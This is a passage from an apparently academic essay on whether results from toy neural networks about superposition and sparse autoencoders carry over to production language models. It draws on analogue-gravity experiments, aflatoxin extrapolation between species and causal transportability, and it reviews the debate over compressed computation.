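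Evans and Thébault also argue that experiments can provide knowledge of an inaccessible target. Their example is nuclear reactions in a star's core. Light produced there travels only about a centimetre before it interacts with matter, so the light that reaches Earth comes from the star's outer layers. Astrophysicists still worked out which reactions take place in the core. They used the mix of isotopes in stars and in space to rule out reactions that would leave the wrong by-products. They also combined estimates of stars' lifetimes and core temperatures with reaction rates measured in laboratories to rule out reactions that would run too fast or too slowly.

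Evans and Thébault use the term inductive triangulation for this practice of supporting one kind of inductive inference with other, independent kinds. They judge that these lines of evidence made the model of stellar reactions well supported. It became established only after physicists detected neutrinos, particles that escape the core almost unhindered. The first measurements did not match the prediction, and the mismatch was resolved only after physicists learned that neutrinos change type as they travel.

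The example refutes any general rule that experiments cannot be evidence about inaccessible things. It gives less support to using dumb holes as evidence about black holes, because the nuclei in a particle accelerator are of the same kinds as those in a star, and the decisive evidence came from particles that had left the star's core. In *Beyond the limits of analogue experiments*, a 2022 conference talk, a speaker from the University of Geneva answered that the sceptics doubt one substantial assumption rather than induction in general. The assumption is that the laboratory system and the target are of the same type, and it needs independent support.

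Evans and Thébault do offer a way to find evidence that inferences between types of system are reliable. Researchers can observe an effect in one type, predict it in a second, and then look for it there. Each successful prediction counts as evidence. But they accept that if researchers have little confidence in the universality arguments, no number of analogue experiments could make Hawking radiation in black holes well supported.

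The same procedure would be easier to follow with neural networks. A researcher could use a toy network to predict what happens in a small network trained on real text, check the prediction, and then repeat this with larger networks. The predictions would have to be about something measurable in each network, such as the effect of deleting a direction.

### Material analogy

Nappo and Cangiotti also think the circularity objection would rule out good evidence in other cases. In 1610, Galileo argued that the Moon has mountains because the wavy lines on its surface resembled the shadows that mountains cast on Earth. His argument depended on light travelling in straight lines on the Moon, which was not well confirmed at the time. Nappo and Cangiotti argue that, by the sceptics' standard, the wavy lines would have been no evidence for lunar mountains.

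Their own account comes from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who distinguished formal from material analogies in 1963. In a formal analogy, two systems correspond only in structure. In a material analogy, they also have similarities that researchers can recognise before they draw the inference. Predictions about people from the effects of a drug on mice, for example, rely on known biological similarities. Hesse set three conditions for a material analogy:

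- researchers can recognise the known similarities independently of the inference;
- these similarities are causally relevant to the predicted one, or help to explain it;
- there is no known or expected difference that directly undermines the comparison.

Nappo and Cangiotti argue that dumb holes meet these conditions. Dumb holes and black holes both have a stable horizon that waves cannot escape and a maximum wave speed. In both, physics at very small scales might affect how the waves behave. Physicists accept all of this without relying on Hawking's calculation. The calculation also does not specify a mechanism that produces the radiation, so their shared features could be what matters.

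This reply challenges the step from class membership to the modelling framework. If researchers can establish relevant similarities in some other way, they don't have to assume that the disputed framework is accurate. The reply succeeds to that extent, but it provides only weak support. The question of whether the shared features are enough to produce radiation, whatever happens at short wavelengths, is close to the original question. The condition about differences is also easy to meet if little is known about the target. Nappo and Cangiotti call the support limited and defeasible, and think that significant confirmation would have to come from elsewhere, such as direct observation.

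Under Dardashti and colleagues' model, experimenters do better to use sources that physicists understand less well. Nappo and Cangiotti instead recommend making the source more like the target, and they see little value in a new kind of source unless it introduces a similarity or difference relevant to the problem.

Hesse's conditions give different results for different claims about superposition. Engineers know, without assuming anything about superposition, that toy networks and production models work and learn in similar ways. At least one of these similarities, the use of nonlinear functions, is also relevant, because the linear version of the toy model gains nothing from superposition.

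The main doubt is that toy networks and language models are trained on different losses. Training penalised the toy network directly for each feature it failed to store, but it penalises a language model only for wrong predictions about text. If nobody knows whether this difference matters, the toy results give limited support to the claim that superposition occurs in language models. They give hardly any support to the claim that language models' features form pentagons or antipodal pairs, since the geometry varies even among toy networks.

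### What sceptics leave to toy models

Sceptics still see some uses for analogue experiments. Crowther and colleagues say that they can provide a proof of concept, help researchers explore a modelling framework, and show whether an effect persists across different systems.

Without disputing the circularity objection, Field (2021) argues in *The latest frontier in analogue gravity* that analogue experiments have other uses even if it is correct. One is to detect a more general phenomenon that the laboratory system itself exhibits. In 1971, the physicist Yakov Zel'dovich predicted that a rotating, absorbing cylinder would amplify waves, an effect connected with rotating black holes. Experimenters later sent sound through a spinning, absorbing disk and measured amplification of about 30%. They observed the general effect directly, so they did not need an analogy. Similarly, a toy network is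 direct evidence for the general claim that trained networks can use superposition.

Another use is to test whether an effect still occurs outside the conditions in which theory predicts it. Researchers in Nottingham observed waves gaining energy from a rotating vortex in water, although the flow broke several of the conditions that the comparison with a black hole requires. This showed that the effect was more robust than the theory implied. Toy experiments in which superposition could realistically disappear would have the same use.

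Field also suggests that such experiments can build up results about how the target would behave if it had certain properties. The critical width that Guo and colleagues found is one such result. It would be useful for a language model if researchers could estimate the quantities in its formula and had reason to think the formula applies to that model.

Many philosophers think analogies in general have a similar role. Crowther and colleagues cite Paul Bartha's account, in which an argument by analogy starts from known similarities between two systems and a further property of one, and concludes that the other has the same property or a similar one. On the usual view, the argument makes this conclusion plausible enough to investigate but does not confirm it. A toy result might therefore justify training a sparse autoencoder on a language model, but the evidence about the language model would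 have to come from that experiment.

Plausibility and confirmation are hard to separate completely. If an analogy makes a hypothesis worth testing by making it seem more likely to be true, then it has slightly confirmed the hypothesis in the Bayesian sense. Crowther and colleagues allow for this. They say analogue experiments can confirm a hypothesis only if ordinary analogies can too. They therefore disagree with Nappo and Cangiotti less than it first appears, at least if any increase in probability counts as confirmation.

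Toy models can also show that something is possible. Sullivan discusses this role in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, which examines machine-learning models that scientists use to study the world. A standard example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Simulated residents on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and the board becomes segregated even if their preference for similar neighbours is weak. The model leaves out moving costs and institutional racism, among much else. On a common interpretation, it shows how segregation could arise, but explaining why any real city is segregated would require evidence from outside the model.

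Sullivan also describes a more generous interpretation by the philosopher James Nguyen. On this view, Schelling's model supports the claim that a city whose residents have such preferences is susceptible to segregation. Similarly, the toy network would support the claim that a layer is susceptible to superposition if it has too few dimensions for its sparse features. This is weaker than saying that a particular language model uses superposition, and it doesn't establish whether that model meets the conditions.

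The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda complains that people often write detailed research proposals about toy models without a step to check whether the same thing happens in real language models, which he considers a crucial mistake. Sceptics about dumb holes think that nobody can make the necessary check, whereas Nanda objects that researchers often could make it but do not.

### Is a production model inaccessible?

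Evans and Thébault divide phenomena that people cannot perceive directly into three groups. Physicists can manipulate some, such as the spin of an electron. They can detect but not manipulate others, such as the merger of two black holes. They can neither detect nor manipulate the rest, such as events inside a black hole's horizon.

A production model's developers can read and alter its weights and activations, which puts these quantities, at least for them, in the same category as electron spin. If a toy result suggests a claim about these quantities, developers can test it on the production model itself. By Crowther and colleagues' definition, the toy study would then not be an analogue experiment, and the circularity objection would not apply.

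Every number in a neural network is available, but several sets of directions may fit those numbers equally well, so recording more activations may not identify the true features. This differs from the problem with a black hole, whose signal is too faint to detect.

Whether a production model is accessible therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim about a production model | Can its developers test it directly? |
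|---|---|
| A decoder can predict a named property from the activations | Yes, with labelled texts |
| The model behaves the same with reconstructed activations | Yes, by running the altered model |
| Removing a direction changes the model's behaviour in a stated way | Yes, by intervening on the activations |
| A layer stores more features than it has dimensions | Only indirectly, because nobody can count its true features |
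| The directions found by a sparse autoencoder are the true feature directions | No, because nobody has the true directions |

The circularity objection is strongest against the claims in the last two rows. Even there, developers have more evidence than physicists have about Hawking radiation. If a proposed set of features is right, it should predict how the model responds to new texts and to changes in its activations. These tests resemble the evidence from isotopes and stellar lifetimes, which ruled out wrong accounts of a star's core before anyone had detected neutrinos from it. A failed prediction counts against a proposed set of features, but several sets may make the same successful prediction. A toy result could add to this evidence, as Evans and Thébault think analogue experiments can add to other evidence about black holes. It would still need support from the production model, which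 leads to the extrapolator's circle, where showing that the toy network resembles the production model seems to require already understanding the production model.

Outside researchers may be in a worse position. If a company does not release a model's weights, they can usually study only its inputs and outputs, so they cannot run any of the tests in the table. Unlike a limit set by physics, this one would disappear if the company granted access. Researchers can also test a language model whose weights are public and extend the result to the closed one. They would still be inferring from a source to a target, but both are language models trained on text, so the inference is more like reasoning from one star to another than from a fluid to a black hole. Testing a public model does not solve the problem of identifying the true features, because nobody has a list of them for that model either.

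## The case for transfer after comparing mechanisms stage by stage

Daniel Steel, who named the extrapolator's circle, also proposed a way out of it. His book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is about inferences from laboratory animals to people, and from pilot welfare programmes to new populations. In both cases, researchers know something about the target but cannot run the decisive experiment on it. Steel argues that partial knowledge of the target can justify the inference if it concerns the right stages of the mechanism.

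### The extrapolator's circle

In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott reduces the problem to two questions. What justifies carrying a causal claim over from the animal if researchers have not tested it in the target? If they have, why did they need the animal?

The simplest answer is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, accepts this for effects so large that differences between individuals hardly matter, such as the protection a parachute gives. As a general rule, though, it makes transfer easier to justify when researchers know less about two species, because they have fewer reasons to doubt that the species are alike. A stricter rule would require the same mechanism in both species, but checking this seems to take knowledge of the target species that researchers lack.

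Steel's own method, comparative process tracing, requires less. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, where they can experiment freely. They then compare it with the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would affect the conclusion.

### Aflatoxin in mice, rats and people

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that certain moulds produce on crops. It causes liver cancer in rats, but *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025) reports that a standard strain of laboratory mice developed no tumours even at doses of 150,000 parts per billion. Exposed people get liver cancer more often than others, but that correlation could have another cause, and feeding people the poison to find out would be unethical. Toxicologists therefore wanted to know whether people are more like rats or mice.

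In outline, the mechanism has four stages:

1. Liver enzymes convert aflatoxin into a highly reactive form, an epoxide.
2. Other enzymes neutralise some of the epoxide by attaching it to a small molecule called glutathione.
3. Some of the remaining epoxide binds to DNA.
4. The damaged DNA mutates, which can lead to cancer.

Comparing only the first stage would have wrongly suggested that mice are in the most danger from aflatoxin, because mouse liver preparations form the epoxide nearly twice as fast as rat preparations and about five times as fast as human ones. The second stage protects mice, because their livers neutralise the epoxide about 50 times as actively as rat livers. Human liver has little or no measurable activity of this kind. In one study, the amount of aflatoxin bound to DNA in mice was 1.2% of the amount in rats.

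Experiments on mice showed that this difference matters. Depleting the animals' glutathione raised DNA binding 30-fold. *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes* (Gerdemann, Cramer and colleagues, 2023) reports that mice bred without one of the neutralising enzymes had 100 times as many DNA adducts (places where aflatoxin has bound to DNA) as ordinary mice. Steel also cites evidence that aflatoxin causes the same kind of mutation in living rats and in cultured human cells, and concludes that the rat is the better guide to people.

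### When a late stage can stand in for earlier ones

Researchers did not have to trace the whole process in a living person. If stages B and C of a mechanism cannot be observed in the target but the later stage D can, they need only compare D, provided that every difference at B or C that could affect the outcome would also show up at D. DNA binding is such a stage, because differences in how fast a liver makes or neutralises the epoxide should change how much of it reaches the DNA.

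B and C can differ even when D matches, because fast production and fast neutralisation could leave as much epoxide as slow production and slow neutralisation. A match at D shows only that any such differences cancel out under the conditions of the comparison, and they may not cancel out under others. When Gerdemann and colleagues gave human liver cells ten times as much aflatoxin, the concentration of one breakdown product rose from 2 to 52 nanomolar, while another rose only from 33 to 46. A match at a high dose may therefore not hold at the doses people get from food.

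The inference also fails if a difference affects the outcome without passing through D, or if it arises after D. Gerdemann and colleagues found that, at the higher dose, rat cells had less than twice as many DNA adducts as mouse cells after 30 minutes. A day later, the mouse cells had lost more than 90% of theirs and the rat cells had more than at the start, so the gap had grown to at least 25-fold. Anyone who compared the species only at 30 minutes would have missed how much better mouse cells remove the damage.

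The two measurements at D must also be comparable. Steel's account compares human cells in culture with cells in living rats, and Trott notes that a sceptic would also want to see rat cells in culture. Steel reported fewer adducts in rats than in human cells, which suggested that the effect in rats was a lower bound for the effect in people. But when Gerdemann and colleagues tested cultured rat, mouse and human cells, the rat cells had the most adducts and the human cells had no detectable adducts. Rat and mouse cells also formed the neutralised product at similar rates.

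On DNA binding alone, the human cells looked more like mouse cells than rat cells. But they came from only three donors, had been frozen, and metabolised little of the aflatoxin. Other researchers have found the product released from damaged DNA in the urine of men in China, so the binding does occur in people. The weak neutralising activity of human liver still favours the rat as a guide, but the late stage does not settle the matter as clearly as Steel's account implies. The recent review *Aflatoxin B1* advises researchers to confirm animal findings with human data before acting on them.

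Reiss doubts that the method can be used often, because researchers must already know where the two mechanisms are likely to differ. Biologists often learn this long after they have accepted the causal claim itself. Learning it can also require a lot of research. Nearly 8,000 publications, for example, have dealt with how animals and people process aflatoxin.

### Reweighting a result for a new population

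Sometimes researchers know exactly how two populations differ and can correct for it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when this is legitimate. In their first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the effect of the same treatment in New York, where people are older on average. If people of a given age respond alike in both cities, the answer is

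P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is a probability in the population of the trial, and P* is a probability in the target population.
- y is the outcome, such as recovery.
- do(x) means that the experimenters assign treatment x. Merely observing people who chose the treatment would be different, since they may differ from others in many ways.
- z is a characteristic that varies between people, here their age group.
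- P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome for treated people of age group z in the trial.
- P*(z) is the share of the target population in that age group.
- Σ_z means that one adds up the results for all age groups.

Suppose the treatment cures 30% of younger patients and 10% of older ones. If 70% of patients in Los Angeles are young, it cures 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% = 24% of patients there. If only 40% of patients in New York are young, the formula predicts a cure rate of 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%.

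The formula can fail even when the data look the same. Suppose nobody recorded age, and z is instead a person's skill in the local language, which correlates with age but has no effect on recovery. If New Yorkers are as old as Angelenos but learn the language earlier, the difference in skill is irrelevant and the original 24% should still apply. But that figure is wrong if the difference in skill reflects a difference in age, and we can't distinguish the two situations using statistics on language skill.

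In a third case, the treatment affects the outcome through z, as a drug may affect heart disease by changing cholesterol. The weights then have to describe the target population under treatment, and researchers need further assumptions to estimate them without a second trial.

Pearl and Bareinboim record such assumptions in a selection diagram, a drawing of causes and effects with an extra arrow into every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. Researchers assume that a variable without an extra arrow works the same way in both. If every variable has one, the populations share no known mechanism and the trial contributes nothing. Pearl and Bareinboim say that researchers must supply this knowledge themselves. Their mathematics only shows what follows from it.

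### What the formula would need in a neural network

Pearl and Bareinboim wrote about populations of people, but their formula could also be used to adapt a toy result to a production model. Let x be a sparse autoencoder design, y the event that it recovers a feature, and z the type of feature. As an invented example, suppose the autoencoder recovers 90% of common features and 40% of rare ones in a toy network. With equal numbers of each, it recovers 65% overall. If a production model has nine rare features for every common one, the predicted rate falls to 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45%.

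The weights 0.1 and 0.9 come from the production model's feature law, and getting them right would require a list of that model's features. This is the extrapolator's circle again, because the correction requires the information that researchers wanted the sparse autoencoder to provide.

Researchers could count how often the autoencoder's latents are active instead, but the latents may not match the model's features. A large share of rare latents might mean that the model has many rare features or that the researcher chose a large autoencoder, which split common features into narrower ones, and the counts alone do not show which explanation is right.

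Even exact counts of common and rare features might not be enough, because the formula assumes that a rare feature is recovered equally well in both networks. One patient's recovery seldom depends on the ages of the other patients, but interference makes a feature's recovery depend on how often other features fire and whether they fire together. The assumption would be safe only if z described the whole distribution of features, including which ones occur together. A production model has only one such distribution, so the sum would reduce to a single term, which is the result in a toy network with exactly that distribution.

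The cholesterol case also has a neural counterpart. Suppose x is the width of a layer and z is the set of features it stores. In the toy networks of Guo and colleagues, changing x changed z, so weights taken from a model of one width would be wrong for another.

The formula is useful even without exact weights, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest values being averaged. If rare and common features each behaved the same way in both networks, the production model's recovery rate would be between 40% and 90% whatever the mix. The less the result varies across feature laws, the less researchers need to know about the real one. A universality argument is the limiting case, in which the result is the same for every permitted feature law and the weights make no difference.

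### Starting from the claim about the target

Reiss argues that talk of external validity encourages researchers to establish a claim about a convenient system, such as a toy network, and then ask how far it extends. He thinks they should start with the claim about the target and ask what evidence it needs.

Reiss makes part of his argument with arithmetic. Suppose a claim about the target has probability p of being true, given direct study of the target. The matching claim about the model system has probability q, given an experiment on that system, and the inference from the model system to the target is reliable with probability r. Reiss argues that the indirect route is worth taking only if rq is greater than p. If r is 0.85 and p is 0.7, q must be above about 0.82. This treats the two routes as rivals, although researchers can combine evidence from both. It still shows that a very reliable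 toy experiment cannot make up for a weak inference to the target. If r is 0.5, rq cannot be above 0.5, even if researchers are certain about the toy network.

Reiss also distinguishes support for a claim from its warrant. Support is any evidence we would expect to find if the claim were true. Warrant is how well the evidence as a whole justifies the claim, and it grows as researchers rule out other explanations.

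Animal experiments can support a conclusion about people without any argument that the animal resembles them. According to the International Agency for Research on Cancer, every known human carcinogen that researchers have tested adequately in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. We would therefore expect a human carcinogen to test positive in animals. But a positive test doesn't by itself warrant the conclusion that a substance causes cancer in people, because the substance might harm only the animal.

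Interpretability has no comparable record for recovering features. To compile one, researchers would need a set of production models with known features, so that they could check whether the methods that work on those models also work on toy networks. Until such a record exists, success on a toy network lacks even this modest link to production models.

A model system can also make a claim more specific and so easier to test. Mice and rats exposed to vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, developed angiosarcoma of the liver, and doctors later found the same cancer in exposed people. The human cases were strong evidence that vinyl chloride causes this cancer in people, because it is so rare that other causes could hardly explain the association. Toy networks could help in the same way if they predicted a pattern in production models that few other processes would produce. Polysemantic neurons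 are too common for this, since they can appear without superposition. A prediction about which named properties interfere with each other, and by how much, would be a better test because other processes would be less likely to produce the same pattern.

### What might carry over between language models

Someone who says that a mechanism carries over from one network to another also needs to say which aspect of it does. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five possible axes of correspondence:

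| Axis | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job |
| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It is in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | It has the same geometry in the space of weights or activations |

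Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between positions in a text. Some, called 1-back heads, attend mostly to the token (a word or piece of a word) just before the current one. Trott used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine models of each size trained from different random starting points. Trott measured every head's attention on sentences from ten stories at 16 points in training.

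The heads appeared at a consistent point in training. In nearly every copy, 1-back attention rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variance. In larger models, it rose slightly earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak. The layer the heads formed in varied much more. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others, and the variation was even greater between models of different sizes.

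All of these models learned from the same text with the same objective, whereas training data and objective are two of the main differences between a toy network and a language model. Trott deliberately chose this narrow comparison as an easy case that should succeed if generalisation is possible at all. The study also measured only where the heads attend, so it did not establish that they do the same job.

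Still, one aspect of a mechanism transferred between these models while another did not, and the same could happen with superposition. The claim that superposition occurs is functional on Trott's axes, and the claim that features form pentagons is configurational.

### Which measurement supports which claim

Comparing two mechanisms in stages requires measurements of each stage, and interpretability researchers often describe their measurements too generously. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims by a scheme of Pearl's, the causal ladder, with three rungs. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

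1. Association: certain activations predict whether the model will refuse.
2. Intervention: changing those activations changes how often it refuses.
3. Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, where the model complied, a stated change would have made it refuse.

Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the method had shown. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. They place sparse autoencoders on the first rung because more than one set of directions can give a low reconstruction error.

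Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that a component may affect behaviour without doing the job researchers attribute to it, because the rest of the network also responds when researchers intervene on it. For example, when researchers delete an attention head, later components can partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input.

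Hu and colleagues also advise researchers to check what stays the same across training runs, because the stable description may be at a different level from the one they started with. For example, individual latents can change from one sparse autoencoder to the next while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same. A comparison between toy and production models might therefore work for groups of directions but fail for single ones.

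### Six stages from feature law to behaviour

Applying Steel's method to superposition requires a chain of stages like the one for aflatoxin. No source supplies one, so this chain extends his method to a new case. It starts with the feature law. Training then favors keeping some features over others, which determines how their directions are arranged. Overlapping directions cause interference, which limits what a readout can recover and therefore what later layers can use.

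| Stage | In the basic toy model | What researchers can measure in a production model |
|---|---|---|
| Feature law | The experimenter sets it | How often named properties occur, and occur together, in labelled text |
| Training pressure | The importance assigned to each feature | The loss, and how much it rises when they delete a direction, at several points in training |
| Arrangement of directions | The columns of W | Angles between directions that probes or sparse autoencoders have found |
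| Interference | Calculated from the overlaps | How the reading for one property changes between texts that differ only in another |
| Readout | The transposed weights and a ReLU | How accurately a stated decoder recovers a property from new texts |
| Use by later layers | Absent | How the output changes when they delete, replace or strengthen a direction |

Developers can measure something at every stage, which toxicologists cannot do with a living person, but most of the measurements apply only to properties that someone has named. The first stage may also lack a single correct description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into features. Larger sparse autoencoders often split a feature into several narrower ones, and the paper suggests that different divisions may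 suit different purposes. If so, a production model has a feature law only relative to a chosen division, and a comparison with a toy network has to state which division it uses.

Deleting a direction also measures training pressure only indirectly. The rise in loss shows how much the finished model depends on that direction, whereas the toy model's importance weights shaped the network during training. If other components compensate for the deletion, the rise will underestimate the training pressure.

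Toy and production models are most likely to differ in the first two stages, so under Steel's rule the comparison should focus on later stages. The next stage is the arrangement of directions, but testing it requires a full set of true directions, which are unknown. Interference is the first stage after that which researchers can test without them, and it plays the role that DNA binding played in the aflatoxin case.

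The test has to use pairs of real texts that differ in whether they are about music and in as little else as possible. If researchers instead add the music direction to an activation vector and take a linear reading for French, they get no new evidence, because the angle between the two directions they had already estimated determines how much the reading changes.

To make the comparison, researchers could choose a few hundred named properties and measure how often each occurs in text, alone and with the others. They would then train toy networks on synthetic features with the same frequencies, use these networks to predict which pairs of properties will interfere most, and check the predictions in the language model. A match would suggest that any remaining differences in the first three stages matter little for these properties. If the predictions failed, that would show that some difference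 does matter, but researchers would still not know at which stage.

This only partly avoids the extrapolator's circle. It does not require a complete list of features, but the properties people can name are unlikely to be a fair sample of everything a model represents. The unnamed features also cause interference, and the experimenter has to guess how many to include in the toy network.

Comparing the two networks at the readout stage would be easier, but it is open to the bypass problem. Properties that often occur together can be predicted from one another, so a probe for French might succeed by detecting something that usually accompanies French text. The feature law then affects the readout without acting through the arrangement of directions, and equal accuracy in the two networks would be weak evidence that they store French in the same way.

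Claims about behaviour also require comparing the last stage. The basic toy model has no later layers, while a language model has many, which are trained alongside the directions they read. These layers may learn to correct for interference or to ignore a feature that a probe can recover. So even if the interference in the two models matched closely, we still wouldn't know whether it causes the language model to make mistakes.

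## Was the toy result itself read correctly? The compressed computation dispute

The three views differ on when a toy result supports a conclusion about a production model, but they share the assumption that researchers have understood the toy network correctly. Researchers have tested that assumption in depth in one case, computation in superposition, where a layer computes more nonlinear functions of sparse inputs than it has neurons. The basic toy model only stores features and reads them back, whereas a language model also has to compute new ones.

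### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute 100 functions. Each of its 100 inputs is zero 99% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. The network has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each input xᵢ.

A fixed random matrix gives every input its own direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The neurons read from this space and write back to it. A residual connection carries the inputs past the neurons and adds them to the neurons' output. The transpose of the same matrix then converts the sum into 100 outputs. The residual connection appears to supply xᵢ, which would leave the neurons to compute only the ReLU part.

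Without superposition, a network could give 50 functions one neuron each and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower squared error than this baseline and treated all 100 inputs about equally. Braun and colleagues concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

They were less sure that this was computation in superposition, which should depend on sparse inputs. They suspected that their network depended on sparsity less than expected, but their experiments were inconclusive, so they used a separate term, compressed computation. They chose the 1,000-dimensional space because the trained network beat the baseline there, while narrower spaces caused more interference.

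Braun and colleagues built the network to test a method that splits a network's weights into components, ideally one for each mechanism. The method found components that matched the 100 functions. The significance of this result depends on whether the network computes in superposition.

### An unintended term in the target

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the neurons had a second task. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but not exactly, so the residual connection adds a little of every input to the other outputs. In matrix form, it returns x − Mx instead of x, where M contains the overlaps between the directions with their signs reversed. Because the full target is x + ReLU(x), the neurons have to supply

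ReLU(x) + Mx

For example, suppose the directions of two inputs overlap by 0.03 and the second input is 1. The residual connection then adds 0.03 to the first output, and the neurons have to subtract it.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain layer of 50 neurons on this target, with no residual connection or random embedding. It reproduced the original results, and a random M worked in much the same way. They could then change the mixing term and leave everything else alone:

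- With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs.
- With a random M, the error fell as the mixing grew stronger, up to a typical entry of about 0.03, and then rose again.
- When they took a network trained with mixing and trained it further without mixing, its error immediately returned to the baseline's. The mixing had therefore not merely helped training find a solution that also works without it.

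Random directions in 1,000 dimensions also typically overlap by about 0.03, which is one divided by the square root of the dimension. So the width Braun and colleagues chose for the network's good performance may have provided close to the most helpful amount of mixing.

The trained weights also follow the mixing term. The neurons' input and output directions lie mostly among the 50 directions along which M is most strongly positive, and the combined input and output weights correlate strongly with the entries of M. This is probably because a neuron shared by two inputs leaks each one into the other's output. These leaks are all errors on the clean target, but training on the mixed target can make them match the entries of M. The inputs did share neurons, but this did not make the network better at computing 100 ReLU functions.

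The "probably" in the title is justified. The weights that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M alone beat the baseline but did not match the trained network, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. They also did not calculate how well a network with one neuron per function could do on the mixed target. Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single runs and have no error bars.

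### A different loss produces a shared code

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and then varied the loss. With squared error as the loss, the network computed half of the 100 functions almost perfectly and failed to compute the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well.

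The fourth power weights large errors more heavily relative to small ones. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 0.5. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as sixteen, so ignoring a function completely becomes a bad choice.

The standard deviation of the functions' errors divided by their mean measures how evenly the network treated the functions. This ratio would be 1 if half the functions had no error and the other half all had the same nonzero error. It was 0.999 under squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 when the loss used exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. Across ten random starts, it varied by at most 0.003.

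In the network trained on the fourth power, each feature has a code, a set of five to seven neurons that fire when the feature is active. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes. The output weights nearly reverse the input weights, so they read out a feature from roughly the same neurons that encode it.

Two tests support this account. In the first, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation strengths that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. They tested every pair of features whose codes had the same length, and the second feature's output was the strongest each time.

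In the second test, they kept only the list of which neurons belong to each feature, called the feature's code, and replaced the weights with a formula that had three adjustable numbers. These were the input weight for neurons in a feature's code, the input weight for all other neurons, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, compared with 26 to 28 times for networks that ignored half the functions. Hand-designed codes did about as well as the trained one if they overlapped little, so the exact choice of neurons hardly matters.

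The account is still incomplete. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not fully understand why the input weights vary within a code. The network's outputs are also too low, at about 81% of the correct value when one feature is active. For a version ten times as large, they checked only that the errors were even and did not look for the code itself.

### A replication and its controls

Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so a replication by other researchers is valuable. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained networks with 50 to 400 neurons, using 10 or 20 random starts for most settings. The two losses produced very different codes at every width.

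They also found that the networks trained on the fourth power had the larger squared error, 0.00119 compared with 0.00083. The baseline that ignores half the functions also has a squared error of about 0.00083 at this sparsity, so the shared code is worse than ignoring half the functions by the measure that Braun and colleagues originally used. This is probably because the shared code produces small errors in many outputs that should be zero, and small errors count for more under squared error than under the fourth power.

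In these networks, raising the loss exponent from 2 to 2.5 is enough to make computation in superposition appear, so a universality argument about superposition that covered every loss would be wrong. Squared error already produces superposition in the toy model of storage, so an argument about storage would not automatically apply to computation.

Comparison with untrained networks also weakens the evidence that training produced a well-organised code. In the networks trained on the fourth power, interference under the best linear readout was within 0.1% of the theoretical minimum, but random directions came within 2% with 50 neurons and within 0.5% with 200.

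Training did increase the number of features that could be active at once while every feature remained linearly readable. With 200 neurons, the limit was about eight, compared with about six for random directions. The trained code's advantage on this measure shrank from 42% with 50 neurons to 18% with 400.

Even with every feature known, Borobia and colleagues made mistakes of their own. They published a list of nine defects they found in their work, including one that had made a comparison between decoders appear to change sign with width.

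### Weights that exist, weights that training finds, and features that the network uses

The claim that networks compute in superposition can mean that suitable weights exist, that training finds them, or that the network relies on the results. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved a claim of the first kind. Their task is to compute the AND of every pair of features, where each feature is either present or absent. For 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and the obvious network uses one neuron for each. Their construction needs far fewer when there are many features:

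1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, and set its bias so that it fires only if at least two of them are present.
2. To read the AND of a particular pair, average the neurons connected to both features.
3. Other features sometimes set off the same neurons, but if few features are present at once, this adds only a small error to the average.

For a fixed error and a fixed limit on how many features are present, the number of neurons grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. But the power is large, and Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features. The theorem therefore does not establish how wide a practical layer would need to be.

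Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, limit the possible savings by proving that, for a broad class of tasks, computing m′ features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Their conditions differ from those of Hänni and colleagues, so the two results do not conflict.

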